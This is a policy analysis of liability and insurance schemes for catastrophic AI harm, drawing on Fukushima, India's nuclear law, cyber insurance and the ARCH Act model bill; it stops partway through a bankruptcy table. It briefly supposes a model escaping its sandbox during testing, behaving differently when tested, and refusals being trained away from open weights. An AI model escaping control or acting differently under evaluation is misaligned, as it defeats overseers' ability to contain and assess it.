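Suppose a deployer uses an AI agent to help run a power grid. The developer supplies a safeguard that requires a person to approve every change to the grid's controls. Paying the approvers costs the deployer $4 million a year. The yearly chance of a $10 billion blackout is 1 in 10,000 with the safeguard and 1 in 1,000 without it. Removing the safeguard therefore saves $4 million a year but adds $9 million a year in expected losses. Assume that the developer and its insurer could pay the whole $10 billion.

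| Who is liable | Yearly cost to the deployer of removing the safeguard | Does the deployer keep it? | Victims receive after a blackout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deployer with $10 billion | $9 million | Yes | $10 billion |
| Deployer with $2 billion | $1.8 million | No | $2 billion |
| Developer alone, which cannot detect the removal | Nothing | No | $10 billion |
| Developer alone, which detects the removal and charges for the added risk | $9 million | Yes | $10 billion |

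A deployer with less than about $4.4 billion at stake would remove the safeguard even if it were liable, so a developer that can monitor its customers may protect the public better than a lawsuit against the deployer. The developer could charge $9 million more for access without the safeguard, forbid its removal by contract, or design the system so that nobody can switch it off. Monitoring would leave society better off if it cost less than $5 million a year, which is the $9 million in avoided losses minus the safeguard's $4 million cost.

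All of this depends on how well the developer can monitor deployers. It can partly monitor customers who reach the model through its own servers, but it may not be able to monitor an approval step inside a utility's control room. A statute could let the developer recover money from a deployer that removed a safeguard, though the table shows that this would work well against a rich deployer and badly against a poor one. Deployers would then want their own insurance, which would bring back some of the duplicate cover that channelling is supposed to remove.

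Open-weight models are a harder case. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone can download and change a model. If a stranger trains away the model's refusals and causes a disaster, the original developer will have had no way to monitor the change, charge for it or recall the model. Its one important decision was whether to publish. Exclusive liability would make it weigh that decision carefully, and might stop some releases, but the stranger would owe nothing. A statute could treat anyone who substantially alters a model as its developer, but courts would then have to decide how much alteration is enough, and the stranger might be unable to pay.

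Exclusive channelling can also leave victims worse off than ordinary law would. If a developer with $10 billion in assets and $2 billion of insurance caused a $100 billion loss, victims would share at most $12 billion. If a deployer with $200 billion had carelessly contributed to the accident, ordinary negligence law might let victims collect the rest from it, but channelling would bar the claim. Victims of a very large loss therefore benefit from the bargain only if insurance or another source replaces the money they might have collected from other defendants. Trout envisages government cover for losses that the market cannot insure.

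### Why one specialist insurer might do better than many

In 2025 Trout gave a more general account of when insurance reduces harm, arguing that insurers can outweigh the moral hazard they create only where companies already take too little care. He was surprised to conclude that judgment-proofness was not the main problem in frontier AI, because it had been central to his earlier argument. In his view, neither Sam Altman nor Elon Musk would act much differently if the law made their companies hold $20 billion in cash.

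Trout puts more weight on problems that AI developers share. Competitors can copy the results of safety research, so each developer has a reason to do too little of it. An accident at one developer could turn the public against them all, as Three Mile Island turned it against nuclear power, yet each would rather let its rivals pay to prevent accidents. He worries less about ordinary product failures, because customers leave a developer whose product keeps failing.

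Trout compares two ways of making insurance compulsory.

| | Broad, shallow mandate | Narrow, deep mandate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who must insure | Many developers and deployers | A few frontier developers |
| Cover required | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
| Harms covered | Many kinds, mostly small, with exclusions allowed | Specific catastrophes, which insurers may not exclude |
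| Who may provide the cover | Any insurer, including the company's own subsidiary | Independent insurers with strong financial ratings |

Under the broad mandate, insurers would compete for many small policies, do a little checking and wait to learn the risk from claims. That approach suits frequent accidents, such as a chatbot inventing a refund policy, but not a catastrophe that may happen once. The largest developers would use pure captives, which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. A captive has little power to discipline its owner and no reason to coordinate safety work across the industry.

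The narrow mandate requires coverage that insurers do not currently sell. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects that a few might offer up to a few hundred million dollars of coverage at 6 to 10 percent of the policy limit a year, and that coverage much above $500 million would be unavailable. Coverage for a nuclear site with one reactor costs about 0.22 percent of the limit a year. Ignoring expenses, an insurer charging 10 percent would break even if it paid out the full limit once every ten years, so these prices probably reflect uncertainty more than any estimate of how likely a payout is.

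Trout sees this shortage as a chance to shape the market. Developers could form a mutual, an insurer that its policyholders own. If they didn't, the government could push insurers into a joint underwriting association, which would cover the risk jointly and charge more. Either body would probably be the only seller of this cover. It would have few customers to inspect, and no competitor could benefit from its research. With so much money at risk, it could not wait for claims data. Trout prefers the mutual because its owners would share the savings from fewer accidents, could lend it engineers and could pressure one another. Most of the well-known cases in which insurers made an industry safer involve mutuals.

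He also thinks a single insurer works best under strict liability. In negligence cases, courts tend to compare a defendant with the rest of its industry. An insurer that covered the whole industry could therefore keep its claims down by discouraging improvements that would raise the standard for everyone.

A $2 billion policy is still small compared with the disasters it would insure against. If a developer bought the $30 million measure that halves a 1 in 1,000 yearly risk of a $100 billion loss, an insurer with $2 billion exposed would save only $1 million a year in expected claims. It could not offer a discount large enough to pay for the measure. If the accident happened, the policy would cover 2 percent of the loss. The case for the mutual therefore depends much more on shared research, inspection and the power to refuse cover than on the price of its policies.

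Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance. The biographical note to *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, which he wrote with Dattani and Kvist, describes him as a consultant to the company, which his two co-authors founded. He reports that he completed the 2025 research before joining and that the company did not fund it. The broad mandate he rejects would probably bring more business to start-ups that insure everyday AI failures than the narrow one he favours. But any company that sells AI insurance gains when lawmakers believe that insurance makes AI safer, so the evidence from other industries should count for more than his forecasts.

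### What happened in cyber insurance

Daniel Schwarcz, who teaches insurance law at the University of Minnesota, and Josephine Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy at the Fletcher School, expect insurance to do little for AI safety. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) base this view on the failure of an earlier hope for cyber insurance. When the US Department of Homeland Security met with experts in October 2012 to discuss how to expand cyber insurance, officials hoped insurers would learn from claims which protections worked, then reward customers for using them, as fire insurers had done with sprinklers.

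The market grew, but insurers struggled to judge how secure their customers were. They relied on long questionnaires, which might show that a company used multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) but not that some old accounts lacked it. Most insurers based premiums on revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security saw little or no reduction. A surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

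Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that competition made it harder for insurers to inspect customers carefully, because customers and brokers disliked intrusive checks and could go to a less demanding insurer. After an attack, lawyers supplied by insurers sometimes kept findings about failed safeguards out of the record, because a plaintiff might use them against the customer in court. This left insurers knowing less about how to prevent the next attack. Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that governments should require AI companies to report incidents and to test and audit their models.

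*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) accepts much of this history but argues that cyber insurers have since improved. Some now scan customers' systems continuously, and insurers have agreed on a few basic requirements, including multi-factor authentication. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* also says that insurers' worries made multi-factor authentication standard. Schwarcz and Wolff acknowledge that many insurers require it but say insurers often lack good evidence about which measures work best.

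Trout also points out that cyber insurance makes money. In 2017, when the NotPetya attack alone caused about $3 billion in insured losses, American cyber insurers' losses came to only 32.4 percent of premiums. This shows that insurers can set a reasonable overall price and limit their exposure, partly by excluding catastrophes, but not that they made anyone safer. Schwarcz and Wolff had already acknowledged that crude pricing may keep insurers solvent.

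Trout's better argument is that even crude premiums discourage excessive activity. A developer that pays more as it deploys its models more widely has a reason to slow down. But his example of a catastrophic accident is a model that escapes during testing, before it has any customers. A premium based on revenue or deployment would barely reflect that danger. To price it, an insurer would have to look at what the developer was training and how it ran its tests.

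A specialist insurer could do this more easily than a cyber insurer with thousands of customers. It would have only a few developers to examine, and they couldn't switch to a more lenient inspector because cover would be compulsory and no other insurer would sell it. The weaknesses that Schwarcz and Wolff attribute to competition and superficial questionnaires therefore apply much more to the broad mandate than to the narrow one.

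The shortage of data affects both. Trout replies that engineers can attack a live AI system in tests far more cheaply than they can stress a nuclear plant. Such tests can find weaknesses, but they cannot easily establish how often a weakness will lead to catastrophe, and the results could mislead the insurer if the model behaves differently under test. He also notes that nuclear insurers in the 1970s estimated about one serious incident in every 400 reactor-years, which proved more accurate than the government's estimate of one in 20,000. This suggests that insurers can price a risk with few past accidents, though the evidence comes from one industry whose technology changed far more slowly than AI.

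Under strict liability, victims would not need to prove carelessness, so a developer and its lawyers would have less to fear from an honest account of what went wrong. The developer might still hide evidence that its model caused the harm, or that the event met the definition of a Critical AI Occurrence, so Trout joins Schwarcz and Wolff in supporting reporting requirements.

Both sides also expect insurers to avoid catastrophic AI risk if the law lets them. Many cyber insurers already exclude attacks on critical infrastructure, and insurers are excluding more ordinary AI losses too. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites an April 2026 news report that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. If an insurance mandate allowed the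 same exclusions for catastrophes, developers could comply with it while victims would have no claim on the insurer.

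## Fukushima: unlimited liability placed on one operator

Japanese law makes a nuclear operator the only party that victims can sue, as Trout proposes for AI developers, but does not cap the operator's liability. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to three meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant. By March 2026 the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had paid 11.68 trillion yen in compensation. That is about $81 billion at mid-2025 exchange rates, roughly five times the maximum the American nuclear scheme could raise for one accident. TEPCO could not have raised the money alone, and the state advanced nearly all of it.

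### The law before the accident

Under Japan's *Act on Compensation for Nuclear Damage* (1961), an operator is strictly liable for nuclear damage. Nobody else is liable to victims, and Japan's product liability law does not apply, so a victim cannot sue the maker of a defective valve. Once the operator has paid, it can recover money only from someone who caused the damage deliberately, unless a contract gives it wider rights.

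The Act also requires operators to arrange part of the money in advance: 120 billion yen (about $830 million) per site for a large plant. Legislators doubled this amount from 60 billion yen, effective January 2010, according to World Nuclear News' *Japan revises nuclear liability laws*. An operator can meet the requirement with private insurance and an indemnity agreement, under which the state charges a fee to cover losses the insurance excludes.

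The operator must have this sum ready, but it is also liable for all damage above it. If the damage exceeds the security, the government must help the operator pay, but only if it thinks help is necessary for the Act's purposes and only as far as the Diet, Japan's parliament, allows. Those purposes include the "sound development of the nuclear industry" as well as the protection of victims. Victims therefore had an unlimited claim, but the company had limited money and the Act did not specify how much the government would contribute.

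An operator owes nothing if "a grave natural disaster of an exceptional character" caused the damage. The state must then take "necessary measures" to relieve victims, a much vaguer promise than full compensation. The 2011 earthquake had a magnitude of 9.0, so TEPCO had at least an arguable case for the exception, but the government did not apply it and TEPCO remained liable. A broad reading of the exception would have weakened operators' incentive to protect their plants against earthquakes and tsunamis.

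### How Japan paid the bill

The state paid TEPCO 188.9 billion yen under indemnity agreements for its two nuclear sites in Fukushima Prefecture. In an August notice, TEPCO (2026) reported that it had also received 11.55 trillion yen in grants. The prearranged money was therefore less than 2 percent of the total.

The grants come from a body that the Diet created five months after the accident. The Government of Japan's *Nuclear Damage Compensation Facilitation Corporation Act* (2011) justifies public help by the state's "social responsibility" for having promoted nuclear power. It requires every company that runs a commercial reactor or reprocessing plant to contribute each year, including those not involved in the accident. The body later also took on decommissioning. To get its help, TEPCO must agree a business plan with it and obtain the government's approval. The latest plan, NDF and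 TEPCO's *第五次総合特別事業計画* (2026), covers compensation, decommissioning and the recovery of public money.

In November 2026 Japan's Board of Audit reported on how the money moves. 日本時事新聞's *東電の賠償に充てた国の資金、回収は最短2050年度 株価が今のままなら15年延びる 検査院* (2026), a news account of the audit, describes the following steps:

- The state gives the facilitation body special bonds, which the body can exchange for cash when it needs to. The limit is 15.4 trillion yen, up from 13.5 trillion before the 2024 budget.
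- TEPCO asks for money to meet the claims it expects to pay. The body cashes in bonds and passes the money to TEPCO, which pays the victims. By August 2026 TEPCO had made 172 such requests.
- To pay cash for the bonds, the state borrows from financial institutions for a year at a time. It borrowed 7.92 trillion yen this way in the 2025 fiscal year, which ended in March 2026.
- The body pays its yearly profits back to the state. They come from the nuclear companies' contributions, an extra contribution from TEPCO, public money for storing contaminated soil, and any sale of the TEPCO shares that the body holds.

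The ordinary contributions have been 194.6 billion yen a year since 2021. TEPCO pays 67.5 billion of this and the other companies pay 127.1 billion. TEPCO's extra contribution depends on its finances. It paid nothing extra for 2022, when high fuel prices caused a loss, then 230 billion yen for 2023, 70 billion for 2024 and 40 billion for 2025. After the payment for 2024, the state had recovered 3.58 trillion yen and had 7.92 trillion still to collect.

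The auditors calculated when the state would recover the full 15.4 trillion yen under different assumptions about TEPCO's extra contribution and the proceeds from its shares. The official target assumes the shares will sell for an average of 1,500 yen each, but their price averaged about 615 yen in 2025, and the body has never sold any.

| TEPCO's extra contribution each year | Proceeds from shares | Recovery ends in fiscal year | TEPCO's total contributions |
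| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 billion yen, then 100 billion from 2033 | 4 trillion yen | 2050 | 5.14 trillion yen |
| 40 billion yen | 4 trillion yen | 2054 | 4.53 trillion yen |
| 50 billion yen, then 100 billion from 2033 | 1.05 trillion yen | 2059 | 6.58 trillion yen |
| 40 billion yen | 1.05 trillion yen | 2065 | 5.63 trillion yen |

In these scenarios, TEPCO's contributions cover 29 to 43 percent of the money, spread over four or five decades. The company is legally liable for all of the damage but in practice pays for well under half of it. The state also has a strong interest in keeping TEPCO profitable, since a bankrupt TEPCO would make no contributions and its shares would be worthless.

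The calculation leaves out interest, which the state pays from general taxation. Interest cost very little while Japanese rates were near zero, and totalled 50.8 billion yen from 2011 to March 2026. At the March 2026 average rate of 1.287 percent, it would be about 102 billion yen a year. TEPCO's ordinary and extra contributions for 2025 came to 107.5 billion yen, so taxpayers may soon pay nearly as much in interest each year as TEPCO pays towards the debt.

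Electricity customers bear part of the cost too. TEPCO's retail company earned a profit of 209.4 billion yen in 2025 and paid it to the parent as a dividend, to be spent on Fukushima and on strengthening the group's finances, according to TEPCO Energy Partner's *2025年度部門別収支の算定結果等について* (2026). Its margin was 7.5 percent on customers with regulated tariffs and 4.9 percent on the rest. The other nuclear companies also have reason to pass their contributions on to customers where regulators and competition allow it, so households far from Fukushima may be paying for an accident at a plant that never supplied them.

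### What victims claimed and how long it took

TEPCO handles claims itself. A government committee publishes guidelines on which losses TEPCO should pay for and how much, and victims who disagree can ask for mediation or go to court. Victims don't have to prove negligence, but they have to show that the nuclear accident caused their losses, so a family cannot claim under the Act for a house the tsunami destroyed.

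By April 2025, TEPCO had received about 3.9 million applications, according to its *Records of Applications and Payouts for compensation of Nuclear Damage* (2025). It had paid individuals 3.54 trillion yen in about 1.13 million cases, an average of 3.1 million yen (about $22,000). In a further 1.99 million cases, which TEPCO classes as losses from voluntary evacuation, the average payment was about 225,000 yen (about $1,600). Much of the remaining money went to businesses and decontamination.

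Many victims thought the guidelines undervalued their distress and the loss of their communities, and more than 30 groups sued. In 2022, 11 years after the accident, the Supreme Court let stand awards of 1.4 billion yen to about 3,700 people, an average of 380,000 yen each. These were the first judgments to become final, according to The Sun's *Japan's top court orders damages for Fukushima victims in landmark decision*. The committee responded that December by widening its guidelines. From April 2023 TEPCO took claims for the additional compensation from a group it estimated at 1.48 million people, and by March 2026 it had paid 348 billion yen to about 1.37 million of them. It still had not sent forms to about 60,000 people, mostly because it did not know where they lived.

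Plaintiffs also argued that the state was partly liable because it had failed to regulate TEPCO. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in June 2022, and lower courts have followed its ruling. In September 2026 a court in Osaka held that the accident might well have happened even if the government had used its powers. The court found TEPCO liable without asking whether the company had been careless, and awarded about 90 million yen to 103 of the 221 plaintiffs, as Jiji Press' *Osaka Court Orders TEPCO to Pay 90 M. Yen for Nuclear Evacuations* (2026) reports. *日本一法院判决东电赔偿福岛核事故避难者* (张, 2026) reports that the group had sought 2.9 billion yen and that such suits have more than 12,000 plaintiffs across Japan.

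In August 2026, 176 evacuees who had moved to Hokkaido settled with TEPCO for an undisclosed sum and dropped their claims against the state. Their leader, Seiichi Nakate, said "we cannot endure any more exhaustion", according to The Japan Times' *Evacuees from Fukushima nuclear meltdown reach settlement with Tepco* (2026). More than 22,600 people were still evacuees in May 2026, according to Caixin's *福岛核事故15年后东电公司再遭判赔 废炉作业仍棘手* (2026).

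New kinds of damage keep appearing. Since August 2023 TEPCO has released treated water from the plant into the sea, and some countries have restricted Japanese seafood. TEPCO has paid about 90 billion yen on some 1,100 claims for the resulting losses. The auditors found that it had deducted 433 million yen from 12 of these payments because the firms had received public subsidies to find new buyers for scallops and sea cucumbers. The economy ministry had told TEPCO that the subsidies were not meant to make up for losses, and TEPCO eventually accepted that the deductions were wrong. A company that calculates the compensation it owes has a financial incentive to make deductions like these.

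TEPCO's forecast of the final compensation total rose from 12.3 trillion yen in August 2021 to 13.8 trillion in March 2026, and the auditors expect it to rise further. The company has already paid 97 times the 120 billion yen of security required for one site, and the forecast is 115 times that amount. If Japan had capped liability at 120 billion yen, the state would probably have helped victims anyway, but the help would have depended on what the Diet approved. Under the 1961 Act, victims could sue and win more than the guidelines offered, and TEPCO and the state had to find the money.

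### Did unlimited liability make the plant safer?

Suppose flood defences cost 2 billion yen a year and would prevent an accident costing 20 trillion yen. An operator that expects to bear the whole loss should build them if it puts the yearly chance of the accident above 1 in 10,000. If it expects to bear a third of the loss, it should build them only if it puts the chance above 1 in 3,300. If it expects to lose only 120 billion yen, the threshold rises to 1 in 60. Unlimited liability can therefore make a large difference, but only if managers take the danger seriously. An operator that puts the chance at 1 in a million won't build the defences in any of these cases.

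A 2002 government assessment warned of large earthquakes off the coast, and JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025) links that assessment to a possible tsunami of up to 15.6 metres. The tsunami that hit the Fukushima plant was about 15 metres high. In 2012, an independent commission set up by the Diet concluded that the disaster was man-made. It found that TEPCO, the plant's operator, and its regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power, but had failed to prepare for it.

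As at Three Mile Island, the owner also stood to lose its own plant, and decommissioning Fukushima Daiichi will cost at least 5.8 trillion yen. TEPCO may have expected a rescue, since it supplied the capital with electricity and the 1961 Act provided for state aid. But doubt about the forecast explains its inaction at least as well. The Onagawa plant, which belongs to another company and is closer to the earthquake's epicentre, stood on higher ground and shut down safely. Both companies had unlimited liability, so something else must explain the difference, such as engineering judgment or the terrain.

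Many of the commission's recommendations concerned regulation, including closer oversight of power companies, new standards for the regulator and a revision of nuclear law. The government still reports to the Diet each year on its progress, most recently in the Cabinet Office's *令和７年度 東京電力福島原子力発電所事故調査委員会の報告書を受けて講じた措置*.

### The suit against TEPCO's executives

In 2012 a group of 48 shareholders sued five former executives over the disaster on TEPCO's behalf, so any award would have gone to the company. They eventually sought 22 trillion yen, according to Fortune (2022). The executives replied that the 2002 assessment was unreliable and that they could not have foreseen such a large tsunami.

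In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four former executives of the operator to pay 13.3 trillion yen for failing to act in time on scientific warnings. The award was thought to be the largest ever in a Japanese civil suit, according to AFP's *Japan court rejects $92 bn damages verdict against Fukushima operator ex-bosses* (2025). CNIC's *News Watch*, a bulletin from an anti-nuclear group, reports that more than half of it was for compensation to victims and the rest for decontamination and decommissioning. Shared equally, the award came to about $23 billion per executive. None of them could have paid more than a tiny fraction of that, so the amount was largely symbolic, though they did face a real threat of losing everything they owned.

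The Tokyo High Court overturned the award in June 2025. It held that the executives could not have foreseen the tsunami and that long-term forecasts were not "pressing data" requiring immediate action, as MarketBeat's *Japanese court rejects damage claims against utility executives over Fukushima disaster* (2025) reports. The plaintiffs said they would appeal to the Supreme Court. Criminal courts had already acquitted three of the executives of negligence, and an appeal court upheld the verdict, according to The Standard's *Tokyo court upholds not guilty verdict for ex Tepco execs over Fukushima*.

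Judges are right to worry about hindsight, because a board receives many alarming forecasts and most never come true. But data seldom shows an urgent danger before a rare disaster. If the High Court's test stands, a director who leaves an uncertain warning unresolved is safer from liability than one who commissions a further study that confirms the danger.

### Suppliers in Japan and India

Several thousand people sued General Electric, Toshiba and Hitachi, which had supplied the Fukushima reactors, arguing that the suppliers' immunity was unconstitutional. The Tokyo District Court dismissed the case in 2016 because the 1961 Act places liability on the operator alone. TEPCO could recover money from the suppliers only for deliberate harm or under a contract, so a design fault would probably have cost them nothing in compensation. The victims already had a solvent defendant because the state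 was financing TEPCO, so the suit mattered more for accountability and future reactor design than for their compensation.

India took a different view because of Bhopal, where gas from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in 1984. Union Carbide, the American company whose Indian subsidiary owned the plant, settled for $470 million. Many Indians thought this was far too little, and Parliament was unwilling to exempt foreign suppliers from liability when it passed a nuclear liability law in 2010.

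India's 2010 law made the operator strictly liable up to 15 billion rupees, about $180 million. After paying, the operator could recover from a supplier whose defective equipment or poor service had caused the accident, even if their contract didn't provide for it. Norton Rose Fulbright's *SHANTI Act* calls the suppliers' exposure open-ended and a key reason foreign reactor companies were reluctant to enter India. An insurance pool set up in 2015 did not reassure them. CSIS's *Back in Play* attributes the pool's failure largely to the cost of cover and the liability that remained.

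An operator could hardly reclaim more from a supplier than it had paid, so this right alone should not have exposed a supplier to much more than $180 million. Suppliers were probably more worried about lawsuits outside the nuclear law. According to Madhyamam, the old rules left operators and suppliers open to litigation under several Indian statutes. A large manufacturer could have absorbed a $180 million loss, but it could not estimate the size of a claim like the one after Bhopal.

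In December 2025 India replaced the law with the SHANTI Act, which also opens nuclear power to private companies. An operator can now recover from a supplier only if a written contract allows it or if someone caused the damage intentionally. The Act replaces the flat cap with limits based on a reactor's thermal power, the heat it produces. The state pays for damage above the operator's limit, up to an overall ceiling of 300 million special drawing rights (an international unit of account), or roughly $400 million. The government can raise that ceiling.

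| Reactor's thermal power | Most the operator pays | State pays, up to the ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Over 3,600 megawatts | 30 billion rupees (about $360 million) | About $40 million |
| 1,500 to 3,600 megawatts | 15 billion rupees (about $180 million) | About $220 million |
| 750 to 1,500 megawatts | 7.5 billion rupees (about $90 million) | About $310 million |
| 150 to 750 megawatts | 3 billion rupees (about $36 million) | About $364 million |
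| Up to 150 megawatts | 1 billion rupees (about $12 million) | About $388 million |

The top limit is twice the old one, but it applies only to very large reactors. A plant that generates 1,000 megawatts of electricity produces about 3,000 megawatts of heat, so its operator still owes at most 15 billion rupees, and inflation has made that sum worth much less than it was in 2010. Victims of a large accident would share the same $400 million whatever the reactor's size, so the graded limits mainly affect how much of it comes from the operator and how much from the taxpayer. The total is 0.5 percent of what TEPCO has paid.

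Critics also object to parts of the Act other than its caps. *Shanti Act Advances Reform, Streamlines and Dilutes Liability* (Sharma, 2026) argues that the Act weakens liability as well as simplifying it. The Wire points out that the old law let victims bring ordinary tort claims against operators, while the new one bars civil courts from hearing matters that the government's claims bodies can decide. This restriction probably hurts victims more than the change to supplier recourse, because money recovered from a supplier would have gone to the operator.

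It is too early to know whether the change will bring suppliers back. India has about 9 gigawatts of nuclear capacity and wants 100 by 2047. In July 2026 the government told Parliament that it had not yet granted any private licences (webindia123, *Govt informs Parliament no private nuclear licences granted as SHANTI Act rules*, 2026). Draft rules issued in August would require operators to carry insurance or other security, and would have experts review the liability limits every five years (The Pioneer, *DAE mandates insurance cover for nuclear operators*, 2026). *US Nuclear Industry Readies Detailed Submission On India's SHANTI Rules* (Mehta, 2026) reports that American nuclear companies were preparing comments on the rules, including those on liability.

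India's experience supports the claim that suppliers care about channelling, but it does not show whether supplier liability makes reactors safer. Foreign companies largely stayed away, so the threat of recourse had little chance to improve their designs. The threat may have prevented some accidents by keeping some reactors from being built. Whether that was a benefit depends on how dangerous those reactors would have been and how much harm came from what India burned instead, mostly coal.

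Channelling liability to the operator and capping it are also separate choices. Japan protects suppliers but lets victims claim their full losses from the operator, while India now protects suppliers and caps the operator's liability. If a defective pump caused a $10 billion accident at a large Indian plant, the pump's maker would owe nothing without a contract or proof of intent. The operator would owe at most $360 million, and about $9.6 billion of the loss would exceed the cap. The operator could insist on a contract that makes the pump's maker pay for defects. But with at most $360 million at stake, it has far less reason to do so than a Japanese operator, which could owe the full $10 billion.

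## The ARCH Act model bill: strict liability for AI catastrophes without a cap

The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, would make frontier developers strictly liable, without a cap, for catastrophes that their models cause. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published it in July 2026 as a model bill, which any American state legislature can copy and amend. The bill provides no public money, whereas Japan, which also set no limit on its nuclear operator's liability, had to advance nearly all the compensation itself.

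In Factkeepers' *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026), the business law professor Deven Desai traces strict liability for dangerous activities to an 1868 English decision about dangerous things escaping their owner's control. Desai thinks the rule would suit a model that escapes from its sandbox, an isolated test environment. A court might still find frontier AI too common for the rule to apply, but the ARCH Act would settle that question by declaring it abnormally dangerous to develop, train or release frontier models.

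The Future of Life Institute supports strict liability mainly because victims cannot see what happens inside an AI company. Its summary of the bill, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), calls proving negligence or a defect "an impossible burden" for them. Victims would still have to prove that a particular model caused their loss. If a terrorist used a chatbot while making a biological weapon, the victims and the company would probably argue over whether the chatbot's answers made any difference.

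### What counts as a catastrophe

The Act would apply to harm that reaches any of these thresholds:

- the deaths of 100 or more people
- substantial physical injury or illness to 500 or more people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or of other assets that a state's security, economy, health or safety depends on
- more than $1 billion of damage to property over 12 months

Deaths and injuries can come from one event or add up over 12 months across all of a developer's models. If a developer's models killed 60 people in March and another 45 the following January, the families of the first 60 could not use the Act until January.

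The billion-dollar test counts only damage to property. Suppose AI agents locked thousands of retailers out of their systems for a week and cost them $8 billion in sales. A court might decide that lost sales are not property damage and that shops are not critical infrastructure, leaving the retailers to rely on ordinary law.

The infrastructure test has no minimum loss, so the $40 million power grid break-in that illustrated Trout's near misses could qualify if a court found the disruption "significant". A pathogen that killed 40 people would not, although it might be a much clearer warning of a worse disaster.

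### Which developers would pay

The Act defines a frontier developer as a company that has carried out a training run of more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) and controls a frontier model. The bill puts the figure in brackets, so each state can choose its own. A frontier model must be able to handle at least two kinds of cognitive task and be capable of causing a catastrophe.

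The bill applies its compute test to the company, although the institute's summary describes the covered models as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer that has passed that threshold once is also liable for its smaller models if they are dangerous enough, but a company that has never passed it is not liable under the Act. This is true even if the company builds an equally dangerous model with less computing, for example by training on a larger model's answers. The gap will widen if developers learn to get the same abilities from less computing.

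Liability would also extend to any company with day-to-day authority over how a developer builds or releases models. A large technology company therefore could not avoid liability by putting its models in a poorly funded subsidiary that it continued to run. Passive investors would not be liable, however large their stake.

If several developers contributed to a model, the Act makes them jointly and severally liable, so victims can collect the whole loss from any of them. Suppose company A, which has $15 billion, trains a model, and company B, which has $300 billion, trains it further. The model causes a $50 billion loss, and a court finds A 80 percent responsible. Victims can collect all $50 billion from B. B can then claim $40 billion from A but will get at most $15 billion, so B ends up paying at least $35 billion. If each company owed only its own share, victims would receive at most $25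 billion. The rule gives B a good reason to examine A's safety work and finances before building on its model. LawAI, a legal research institute, also recommended joint and several liability to Congress.

Under the Act's special rule for open-weight models, a developer that publishes a model's weights is strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes that the model, or any model derived from it, causes within five years of release. A start-up that removes the safeguards would owe nothing under the Act unless it was itself a frontier developer.

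The general rule has neither a foreseeability test nor a five-year limit. This could produce an odd result when thieves steal a model's weights. The developer might remain liable for what the thieves' copies do in year six, while a rival that gave its model away would be free of liability. In a statement to the Senate, Arnold warned that penalising theft without restricting publication could tempt developers to publish, since nobody can steal what is already public. The five-year rule removes most of that temptation but not all of it. (A court might hold that the general rule covers published models as well, because the Act's definition of the development chain includes companies that release weights. The drafters should say which they intend.)

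### Deployers, contracts and penalties

The Act's strict liability does not apply to independent deployers, cloud companies, toolmakers, universities or ordinary users, but the Act preserves all other claims against them, so it does not create exclusive channelling. If a utility removed the human approval step from the AI system running its grid, victims of a resulting blackout could sue the developer under the Act and the utility for negligence. That would give a utility with plenty of money a reason to keep the safeguard, and victims would have a second source of compensation if the developer went bankrupt.

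By contrast, the AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill on product liability, would let deployers ask a court to dismiss them from a case if the developer is available and solvent, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). Deployers would then pay mainly when victims could not collect from anyone else. This is simpler for deployers, but it gives them less reason to be careful when they use a rich company's model.

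AI companies' contracts often require customers to cover the cost of lawsuits. The ARCH Act would void any clause that requires someone other than a frontier developer to indemnify a developer for liability under the Act. This would protect small companies from having to pay for disasters they could not prevent or afford.

This clause, read literally, would also void the developer's liability insurance, because an insurance policy is a contract in which an insurer, who is not a frontier developer, agrees to indemnify one. The institute almost certainly did not intend this, and a court would probably try to avoid that reading. But insurers already reluctant to cover catastrophic AI risk would want an explicit exception before they sold a policy.

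The Act sets no limit on damages, which fits its stated aim of placing the cost on the companies that create the risk. Legislatures usually cap civil penalties because the accident does not determine their size, as it does for damages. Under the Act, a state attorney general could seek a civil penalty of up to $5 million per violation, or an unlimited amount if the catastrophe disrupted critical infrastructure.

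The bill does not define a violation, and its liability section makes developers pay for harm without prohibiting any conduct. If a model caused 120 deaths, a court might count one violation and allow up to $5 million, or count 120 and allow up to $600 million. Either sum would be small compared with the damages from a $100 billion disaster.

### What an uncapped claim is worth

The Act does not require developers to carry insurance or hold a minimum amount of assets, and it creates no fund for victims. How much victims receive therefore depends on how much the company that harmed them can pay. Alphabet and Meta, which had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars when Trout wrote in 2025, could probably pay for a $100 billion accident, so their liability would be close to uncapped in practice.

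Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which have no large older business to draw on, are a harder case. A developer with $20 billion that owed $100 billion would have to find the other $80 billion.

Investors might supply more money, but only if they expected the company to earn it back after paying the victims. A catastrophe could easily end that expectation, because customers might leave and the government might order the company to take the model offline.

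Insurance would add very little. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, though one person familiar with the policy put the figure much lower. Even the full $300 million would cover only 0.3 percent of a $100 billion loss.

If a developer went bankrupt, injured people would not be paid first. In a liquidation under American law, creditors are paid in roughly the following order.

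| Order | Who is paid | From what |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Lenders with security, such as a claim on data-centre equipment | The assets pledged to them |
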